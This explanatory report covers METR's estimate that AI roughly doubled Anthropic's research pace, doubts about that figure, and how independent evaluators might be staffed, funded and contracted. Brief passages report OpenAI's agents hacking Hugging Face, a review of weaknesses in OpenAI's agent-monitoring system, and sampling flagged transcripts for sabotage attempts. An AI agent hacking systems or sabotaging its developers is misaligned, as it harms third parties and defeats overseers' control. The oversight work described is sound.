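METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more training compute than before, but that could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it could help explain a steady rise of 10 points a year in the example index, but not the increase to 19 points a year. Computing for experiments is a separate input, and a company that greatly increased it could speed up its research without any help from AI.

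Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed to the speed-up. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, such causes may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is more convincing for a single breakthrough than for hiring, because a company can keep hiring. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had the headcount data to check this, but readers don't have that data.

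Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Staff also described early signs of AI making research contributions by itself in several parts of model training, but said that most of the speed-up still comes from AI assisting people.

The timing fits too, since the acceleration seems to begin around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but other causes could also explain the timing if they played a large part in late 2025. It would be more informative to know whether teams that adopted AI early also sped up early, and whether research that made little use of AI sped up less.

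The 80% figure deserves much less confidence than the 1.9, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it and its staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The simplest way to estimate AI's contribution from these two figures is to treat the effects of AI and other causes as adding together. In the example, the index rises by 19 points a year instead of 10. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points, or 7.2, and other causes account for the remaining 1.8. Without AI, the index would have risen by 11.8 points, so by this estimate Anthropic is improving its models 19/11.8 = 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI.

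That 1.6 measures something different from the 1.9, which compares Anthropic with its own past. The table shows how the effect of AI depends on the overall acceleration and AI's share of it. The columns for 50% and 100% are illustrative.

| Acceleration compared with the past | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
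| 1.9x | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 3x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |

The causes might multiply rather than add, for example because each new researcher gets more done with AI. Dividing the 1.9 that way gives a factor of about 1.67 for AI and about 1.14 for everything else. The difference from the additive split is small compared with the uncertainty about the 80%. But when causes strengthen each other, no single split is correct, so an assessor should say which calculation a percentage refers to.

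### Why staff reports of a 12-fold gain are weak evidence

In Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff reported an average 12-fold gain in productivity. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Staff voted with emoji reactions, which take a second or two. A few high votes can raise the average a lot. If eight people vote that they are 3x as productive and two vote 50x, the average is 12.4x. The people who use AI most may also be more likely to vote.

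It's also unclear what "12 times as productive" means when people do things they wouldn't have done before. A researcher might have Claude build a data viewer that would have taken two weeks by hand. If the researcher would never have built it otherwise, Claude has saved no time, and the gain is whatever the viewer is worth. Someone asked to choose an emoji will probably base the choice on the two weeks.

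Even if the 12x figure were accurate, it would describe individual uplift, not the acceleration of the whole company. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would probably also be consistent with a much larger or smaller speedup.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to try to estimate uplift. In every economic model Kwa used, coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than 2x.

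If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, eight times the code would mean eight times the research, even though coding is only part of the job. The uplift is lower if people now use far more code for the same research because code has become easier to produce.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His estimate is more careful than an emoji poll, but both concern researchers' output, which can grow much faster than models improve.

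### Whether anything will slow progress down

METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes them in a German translation of part of METR's report. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing, so a company would probably need a notable increase in something else to speed up. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect what the team hoped to confirm.

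METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence that any of these would stop models from improving further in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The finding is also narrower than some summaries suggest. A lack of limits on progress doesn't mean progress will keep speeding up. If the example index kept rising by 19 points a year, progress would continue with no further acceleration. METR says only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. Rodriguez adds that METR can't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

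The evidence METR saw could also have omitted a bottleneck. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and a company might not want to discuss a shortage that limits its research. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which limits METR examined closely and which it had to take largely on trust.

### Doubts about the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, thinks the benchmark scores may show a jump rather than a lasting change. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a large run usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4. In the example, five of last year's 19 points would have come from a jump, and the underlying rate would have been 14 points a year.

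Ord's argument is compatible with METR's finding on training compute. A company can increase its training compute at a steady rate over several years and still use much of it for one unusually large run, which would make the scores rise suddenly.

Newer models' scores can help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the trend, because they should rise at the old rate from a higher level after a jump but keep rising faster if the trend has changed. METR found a lasting change more plausible after seeing the scores of the three internal models that Anthropic finished between July and October. This evidence is useful, but it covers only a few months.

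The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord differently. He says METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on these scores, which are just the evidence Anthropic allowed it to publish. He may well be right, but readers can't use this explanation to choose between 1.4 and 1.9 without seeing the rest of the evidence.

The estimate also depends on where the faster trend begins. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April, it calculated the change in trend from several starting points. With Opus 4.5 as the starting point, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.9. With Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The old rate is nearly the same in both, but the new rate in the second depends on a jump over only two months. METR's later estimate covers a full year and more models, so it should be much less sensitive to this choice.

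METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which could make the recent period look fast by comparison. If the normal rate in the example were 13 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would be about 1.5. METR also raised the possibility that Anthropic understated its earlier progress, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

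Comparison with other developers gives some support to this doubt. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than when they are compared with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its earlier models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. If it was catching up, part of the acceleration could end once it has caught up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

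The most important limitation is probably the type of task. AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so companies can also train models on them. Models might therefore improve faster on these tasks than on messier work, such as deciding which research direction to abandon. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

METR also sees signs that AECI can understate progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, although AI has recently helped to solve famous open problems. Some growth rates also seem to have risen further in recent months, which an average over a whole year would partly hide. These signs don't show that messy work has sped up as much as the benchmarks have.

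The study covers only one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by a similar amount. The 80% also depends on how Anthropic's researchers use Claude. A second assessment at another company would be more useful if it kept METR's dates and method for the main estimate, even if it used better ones for additional estimates.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic published several estimates before METR's report came out:

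| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.9x to 4.3x, depending on the starting point |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2x |
| Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9x |

The last three figures are better read as successive attempts to measure the same change than as evidence that Anthropic sped up from 1.5x to 1.9x within weeks. The 1.5x is a lower bound, and the difference between 1.7x and 1.9x comes from adding newer unreleased models. METR's 95% interval includes all three.

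The August figure may not measure the same thing. Benzinga (2026) describes it as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, which is closer to the 1.6 calculated above than to the 1.9. METR nevertheless concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling, because their uncertainty ranges run from well below two to well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its acceleration threshold, and Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold five days after METR's report.

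On November 5, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders can already examine the AECI results, so the most useful addition would be evidence of how much of the acceleration AI caused.

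## Deciding who should run the measurements

Anthropic invited METR to assess how fast its models were improving. Anyone who wants to repeat such measurements at other companies over several years has to choose among the companies' own staff, nonprofit evaluators, commercial firms, government institutes, and academic or independent research groups, none of which has everything the job requires.

### What the job needs

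To assess acceleration, an evaluator needs scores for unreleased models, the dates when staff started using them, and records of computing and hiring. METR had most of this at Anthropic, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. The six METR staff who have worked inside Anthropic since October have much broader access, but Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still can't see the model architecture, the basic design of the models. This matters because a better architecture could make models improve faster without any help from AI, and METR would have to rule out that explanation without examining the architecture directly.

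The assessor also has to understand the data. A benchmark score may jump because the company changed its scaffold, and an apparent fall in research computing may only mean that someone relabelled the jobs. The people most likely to notice this have often worked at an AI company. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), for example, mentions that it had hired the economist Tom Cunningham, previously a data scientist at OpenAI. An evaluator that hires from AI companies gains knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but it should disclose any shares or other ties its staff still have.

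An independent assessor can publish an unwelcome result without losing anything it needs. Access to models may matter more than money, and a company that dislikes a report can invite a different assessor next time. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, yet NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes its admission that work with nonpublic models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

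Evaluators have little bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. NPR reports that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Measuring acceleration requires a comparison with an earlier period, so the assessor has to keep the same benchmarks and method for years. If the assessor loses its funding after two rounds, a successor without the original data may be unable to continue the series.

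Security becomes harder as an assessor covers more companies, because a single break-in could expose confidential research from all of them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

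Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by working on the company's own laptops, as METR's six staff do at Anthropic. This makes it harder to compare two companies, since neither will want its records on the other's laptop. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for a secure enclave from Carly Tryens, writing for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that gives auditors deep access within defined limits.

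Outside evaluators may also struggle to get honest answers from staff. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who hear about the firings may say less in interviews. An assessment like METR's, with only about 15 interviews, could be much less reliable if a few people held back.

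### What a company gains from a high or a low figure

A company's own staff have the best access and usually the most relevant skill. They can look up any record, they know what the labels mean, and their managers can decide that half of next week's tasks will be done without AI. But the company has a stake in the result.

A high figure helps a company sell its coding tools and may impress investors and recruits. When METR's report came out, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest stock market listing ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

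A company that reports a low figure can postpone safety duties. Anthropic's policy requires further steps at a doubling, so a figure of 2.1 would trigger them and 1.9 would not, although no current method can reliably distinguish the two. A company with a low figure also avoids having to explain why it is speeding up while its chief executive calls on the industry to slow down.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

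The public wording matches Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader of the public report would probably have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own researchers did.

Three months later, shortly before its listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Neither a constant habit of playing down acceleration nor one of exaggerating it for investors would easily explain both the August report and this announcement. A company's incentives are a good reason to check its figure, but we can't infer from them whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low.

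The two incentives don't cancel out, because a company can publish different figures for different readers. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code in June and a less than twofold acceleration in August. Both figures may be accurate, but an investor might remember the eightfold increase while a regulator remembers the smaller acceleration.

Chan and colleagues see a similar risk with experiments. They expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and recruiting, but companies may not report weak ones. A trial that compares AI alone with people using AI could embarrass a company whatever the outcome. If people using AI do far better, the company's claims about autonomous agents look weaker. If AI alone does best, the public may worry about jobs or about losing control of AI.

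A company can commit to a measure, a baseline period and a publication date by announcing them before it has the data. This would matter most near a threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a company that picked its method after seeing the data could defend a figure above or below two.

### Nonprofit evaluators

METR has the most relevant record of any outside candidate. It has tested models on fixed tasks, run randomised trials, and measured acceleration inside a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. That project assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies act against their developers' intentions. It did not measure acceleration, but it shows that four competitors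 will accept the same outside group.

The main weakness of evaluators like METR is their small size. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the whole field is "not robust enough right now".

Relying on METR alone would also leave its judgment untested. Its estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration depends on how its staff weighed interviews and internal records, and another competent team might have estimated 50%. Apollo Research and Transluce, two other small evaluators, could provide a second opinion. They have mostly worked on other questions, so their first attempt might take longer than METR's did.

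### Commercial firms

Commercial evaluators can grow quickly when customers pay. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks for particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in funding in August. Large accounting and consulting firms already have thousands of staff and experience with confidential records.

Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. Faculty will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values, which is different from measuring how fast research is going. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

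Faculty earns money from Anthropic in two ways, so it has more to lose from a report that Anthropic dislikes. Its findings could still be right, but it would be a better choice for work that requires little judgment, such as checking that a company's computing records match the jobs it ran.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. It is unclear whether either measures how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Featured Research* lists the UK institute as a partner, and the institute has used a METR dataset to test how well automated monitors detect problematic behaviour, but neither is evidence that it studies this speedup.

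A government institute doesn't depend on companies to pay its staff, and a legislature could give it the power to demand records. It could also collect, in confidence, figures that competitors wouldn't show each other. Chan and colleagues suggest starting this confidential reporting with AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, and how companies use their computing and spend their research budgets.

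Publishing only industry-wide totals could hide a large change at one company, though. If one company doubled its pace and four others didn't change, the average acceleration would be a factor of only 1.2. A regulator with each company's figures would see the doubling, but the public wouldn't.

Governments also change their priorities. In the US, President Trump has praised AI executives for policing themselves, so a new duty to report to CAISI seems unlikely soon. An institute without legal powers has to ask for access, as any other outside evaluator does.

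### Universities and Epoch AI

Universities and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, can publish almost everything they do, but they mostly see public models. This seriously limits their ability to measure acceleration, which may not show up in public models alone, as thezvi argues.

Outside groups are better placed to compare companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Epoch AI already compares developers in its capability index and could repeat this calculation every few months. The results would be late, because a model enters the public data only after its developer releases it, but nobody would have to negotiate to get them.

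Chan and colleagues also want third parties to estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, and to build tools that companies could adopt, such as software for tracking researchers' time. A university could do both without seeing any company's secrets.

### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are rough judgments, and individual organisations will differ.

| | Company staff | Nonprofit evaluators | Commercial firms | Government institutes | Universities and Epoch AI |
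|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal models and records | Full | By agreement, deep for METR at Anthropic | By agreement | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Very little |
| Research skill | Very high | High, but few people | Varies | Varies with hiring | High, with less knowledge of company practice |
| Independence | Low | Fairly high, but companies can end access | Low if the company pays | High from companies, lower from politicians | High |
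| Continuity | Good while management wants it | Depends on donors | Depends on contracts | Good, if priorities last | Depends on grants |
| Security | Data stays inside | Harder for small organisations | Often experienced with secrets | Probably strong | Often limited |
| Funding | Company budget | Mostly donations | Fees and investors | Taxes | Mostly grants |
| Power to compel answers | Managers can order it | None | None | Only if a law grants it | None |

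AI companies have full access to their own systems but little independence, while universities are independent but have little access. Nonprofit evaluators come closest to having both, but they keep their access only as long as the companies allow it.

### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, wants evaluators to be independent "financially and otherwise". "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" he asked in an interview with CNBC. He wonders whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

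METR relies on donations, which protect it from the companies' influence. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But donors who give because they worry about AI may prefer an alarming result to a dull one, so it is useful to know that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration.

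AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR also received free tokens from Anthropic for its assessment and used them mostly to analyse data. An evaluator with enough donations could buy these tokens, which would remove one small source of dependence. But only the developer could sell it access to an unreleased model.

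A pooled fund would let companies pay without choosing who gets the money. MINT Research reports that AVERI's Miles Brundage raised this idea as a way to finance audits on a larger scale. Anthropic has said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, although it pays Faculty directly for now because it considers the work urgent.

The fund would need its own board to pick evaluators, and contributions would have to be compulsory or committed for several years so that a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report. US bank supervision is a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from compulsory fees on the banks it supervises.

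Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, thinks evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff". He wants governments to license private evaluators. Licensing could stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, but only if evaluators fear losing their licence more than losing a client.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

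Anthropic compares METR's new role to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is good in one respect, because someone who is in the building all year can read drafts, notice when a metric's definition changes, and ask follow-up questions the same day. A visitor given prepared files may not know what to ask.

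The analogy with bank examiners is much weaker on authority. The law requires a bank to answer examiners it didn't choose, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decide not to renew the arrangement. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the analogy works against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and a process that has itself been examined for decades.

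Evaluators who measure acceleration may start to share the assumptions of researchers they sit next to for years, but new evaluators need months to learn what the internal metrics mean. Replacing two of the six evaluators each year would be a reasonable compromise, because four would always have worked on the previous assessment.

Krell's main objection is that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team with employee-level access to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents and still leave some unreviewed.

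Whether he is right depends on what the six are looking for. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 200 people. But one person could read a random sample of 400 in a week, which is enough to estimate the share that shows some fairly common problem to within about five percentage points.

A small sample will usually miss rare events. If one in 10,000 flagged transcripts showed a serious sabotage attempt, a sample of 400 would have only about a 4% chance of including one. So Krell is right about a full audit, which has to find rare and well-hidden problems. But company-wide acceleration shows up in many records at once, so a small team can measure it from a sample.

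### How many people it would take

METR's assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take:

- 2.5 people × 11 weeks = 27.5 person-weeks for each assessment
- 27.5 × 5 companies × 4 quarters = 550 person-weeks a year
- 550 ÷ 46 working weeks = about 12 full-time people

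Twelve people would be roughly a quarter of METR's staff. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $4.8 million a year, or about 7% of the commitments METR announced in August. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It may be much harder to find twelve people who understand how AI companies train models, have the trust of five competing companies, and don't want to work for any of them.

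The estimate leaves out the companies' own work. If the two Anthropic researchers who helped METR each spent half their time on it, that would add 11 person-weeks per assessment, or nearly five more full-time people across the five companies. If a company helped less, the evaluators would have to do more of this work themselves, and they would do it more slowly.

The schedule also has almost no slack. A quarter has 13 weeks, so an 11-week assessment leaves two for agreeing on redactions, publishing, and preparing the next round. But later rounds at the same company should be faster because the evaluators will already know the data.

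A full assessment every quarter is probably unnecessary. Even with a year of data, METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and three more months add only a few models. A full assessment once a year, with short updates in the other three quarters, would take less work. If an update took a fifth as much work as a full assessment, five companies would need 220 person-weeks a year, or about five people. The updates would still matter, since METR can't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

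The six METR staff at Anthropic could manage this easily. They have about 276 working weeks a year between them, and even four full assessments would take only 110 of those weeks. They could spend the rest on incidents, safety practices and the other things METR has promised to examine. But putting six people in each of five companies would take 30 people, more than half of METR's current staff.

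### Checking claims or investigating

Chan and colleagues want companies and third parties to start measuring now, with government support. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, focuses more on what the third parties do. She thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too high-level and imprecise to verify, so third parties should produce new evidence themselves.

To check Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of its research in August, a verifier would have people rate a sample of the same records on the same scale and report whether the result was still close to 26%. An investigator might instead ask whether teams that used Claude more had sped up more, which Anthropic's figure doesn't measure even if every rating is correct.

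Verification is cheaper than investigation, two firms that follow the same procedure should get similar answers, and a company can't easily dismiss a failed check as a difference of opinion. Investigators have more freedom, so they can make more mistakes. Cotra also has some stake in the question, since METR does the kind of investigation she recommends.

For now, though, her argument is stronger for acceleration. An auditor can't verify that a company's pace has doubled until people agree on how to measure pace, and METR's results depended heavily on its assumptions. Such methods develop through investigations. Once several teams have got consistent results using the same method at several companies, accounting firms could take over much of the routine work.

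Cotra adds that open evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its conclusion, they can't tell whether it did careful work or just gave a friendly opinion.

### Dividing the work

Company staff should collect the records, because they already have access to them and know how to label them. An outside group should write the definitions so that different companies count the same things the same way. Each year, an evaluator should then re-rate a random sample of the records. The evaluator could be a commercial firm if a pooled fund pays it.

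Repeated experiments on public models suit universities and independent testers, who can publish everything. For internal models, an outside evaluator should write and hold the tasks, as Andon Labs did with its drone benchmark, because a company that has the tasks might train on them by accident. In a randomised trial, the company has to provide the people and the work, but the evaluator should control the random assignment and analyse the results. Controlling the assignment prevents a manager from quietly moving an urgent task into the group that may use AI.

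A nonprofit evaluator with deep access is the best choice for making the overall judgment, and for now that is METR. It has done this once and has staff inside Anthropic. About every two years, another team should estimate the acceleration and AI's share of it from the same data before seeing METR's answer. This would add 27.5 person-weeks per company if the second team were as fast as METR. A large disagreement between the two estimates would reveal more about the uncertainty than either team's statistical interval.

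A government institute with a legal right to the data might eventually run the measurements better, because no company could withhold the data or replace the institute. But waiting for one would lose years of baseline data, and an institute that started in 2028 would find it hard to reconstruct how fast models were improving in 2026.

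## Getting access and the right to publish, by contract and by law

Unless a law gives a government body the power to demand a company's records, an outside evaluator's contract with the company determines which records the evaluator can see and how much it can tell the public.

Ordinary testing contracts are poorly suited to studies like METR's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with outsiders who test models before release. An evaluator may publish its work for research purposes, but only after OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date is confidential, and so are the terms of the contract.

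OpenAI's terms may only briefly delay publishing a test of a model that is about to launch. But METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic drew on models that the company never released, and under OpenAI's terms such results might never become publishable. One of the excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then an estimate of research speed would be mostly of historical interest.

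OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, another outside tester, have all published after such a review, but outsiders can't count the reports that OpenAI didn't approve.

### What an agreement has to settle

| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Scope | The question, the baseline period, and who can change either |
| Data | A list of records with delivery dates, and what happens if the company refuses one |
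| Interviews | Who picks the staff, and whether anyone else from the company sits in |
| Security | Where the data stay, who can open them, and how soon each side must report a break-in |
| Conflicts of interest | Payment, free computing, shares, and work for competitors |
| Company comments | A fixed number of days, after which the evaluator may publish |
| Removals | A complete list of allowed reasons, and who decides a dispute |
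| Disclosure of removals | The right to say that something is missing and how much it matters |
| Withdrawal | Whether the evaluator may announce that the company pulled out |

Delivery dates matter because evaluators can run out of time before they have the evidence they need. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

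A gap in an acceleration study could be much harder to spot, because if a company forgot to list one internal model, the remaining scores would still form a plausible trend. The contract could require a named manager to confirm in writing that the list of models is complete.

A deadline for comments stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely. METR sent the companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report one week before the planned publication date, made clear that it was giving notice and not asking for approval, and then made minor edits for accuracy. A week is tight for a 100-page report, but two or three weeks should be enough. METR couldn't rule out a much faster pace at Anthropic within six months, so a company that took three months to comment could use up half the warning time.

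METR also gave the companies in that project a "silent exit option", presumably a way to leave without METR announcing it. This may help persuade a nervous company to join, but it would be a bad idea for a yearly series. A company could drop out in the year its research sped up most, and readers would see results only from the companies that were happy to stay.

No contract can remove every pressure on an evaluator. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it disputed. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

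### Keeping a company's secrets

A company has good reason to ask what will happen to its data. METR (2026) sorts company data into four categories, from published results up to highly sensitive information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. An evaluator needs little of this highly sensitive information to test a model's capabilities, but a good deal of it to measure acceleration, including the dates when models became available.

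METR described its safeguards in February. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New staff use mock conversations to practise answering awkward questions. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a certain model can reveal confidential information, and so can a calendar entry on a meeting-room display.

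METR's two security incidents this year show how such precautions can fail. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running agents on a personal cloud server that also held a METR key. A bug in the researcher's app silently turned off the login. Over three weeks, attackers used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice at first because its own evaluations also use many credits and the key had no spending limit, since the credits were free.

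The May incident is more relevant to company secrets. A database that should have held only non-sensitive data also contained some outputs from sensitive models, and a bug made them accessible in principle. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any non-public data. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems. A company could also reasonably ask for regular checks that its data are stored where the evaluator thinks they are.

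The alternative is to keep everything on the company's premises. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

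Companies also worry about what evaluators will remember. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second restriction would be manageable. An assessment like METR's takes 11 weeks, so one team could visit four companies in a year, one after another, with about eight weeks left over. If companies also demanded a three-month break between visits, each visit would take 24 weeks and a team could make only two a year. Covering five companies in a year would then take three teams, and a comparison between companies would rely on people who had each seen only one or two of them.

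### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed, using the phrase "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month, asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

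The companies were less generous in private talks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies feared leaks of trade secrets and, on October 5, still wanted tight control over what evaluators published. By October 8, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

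Anthropic's reply largely confirms the report for new evaluators. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with its contracts. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 require written approval before any publication, and in the summer's monitoring review METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI may have changed its position by October, and the right to remove passages is narrower than the right to block a whole report. An evaluator should still get the terms in writing, even when a company calls them "standard practice".

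On October 14, METR proposed its own terms. According to Reuters, they included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

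### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its system the next day. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

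The first tier may be acceptable as a trial period. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. But a company that keeps an evaluator in the first tier for years can read every result before deciding which to release.

METR's third-tier terms cover much of what it had proposed. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement doesn't guarantee privacy, so an employee may still want to know whether a manager can find out who said what.

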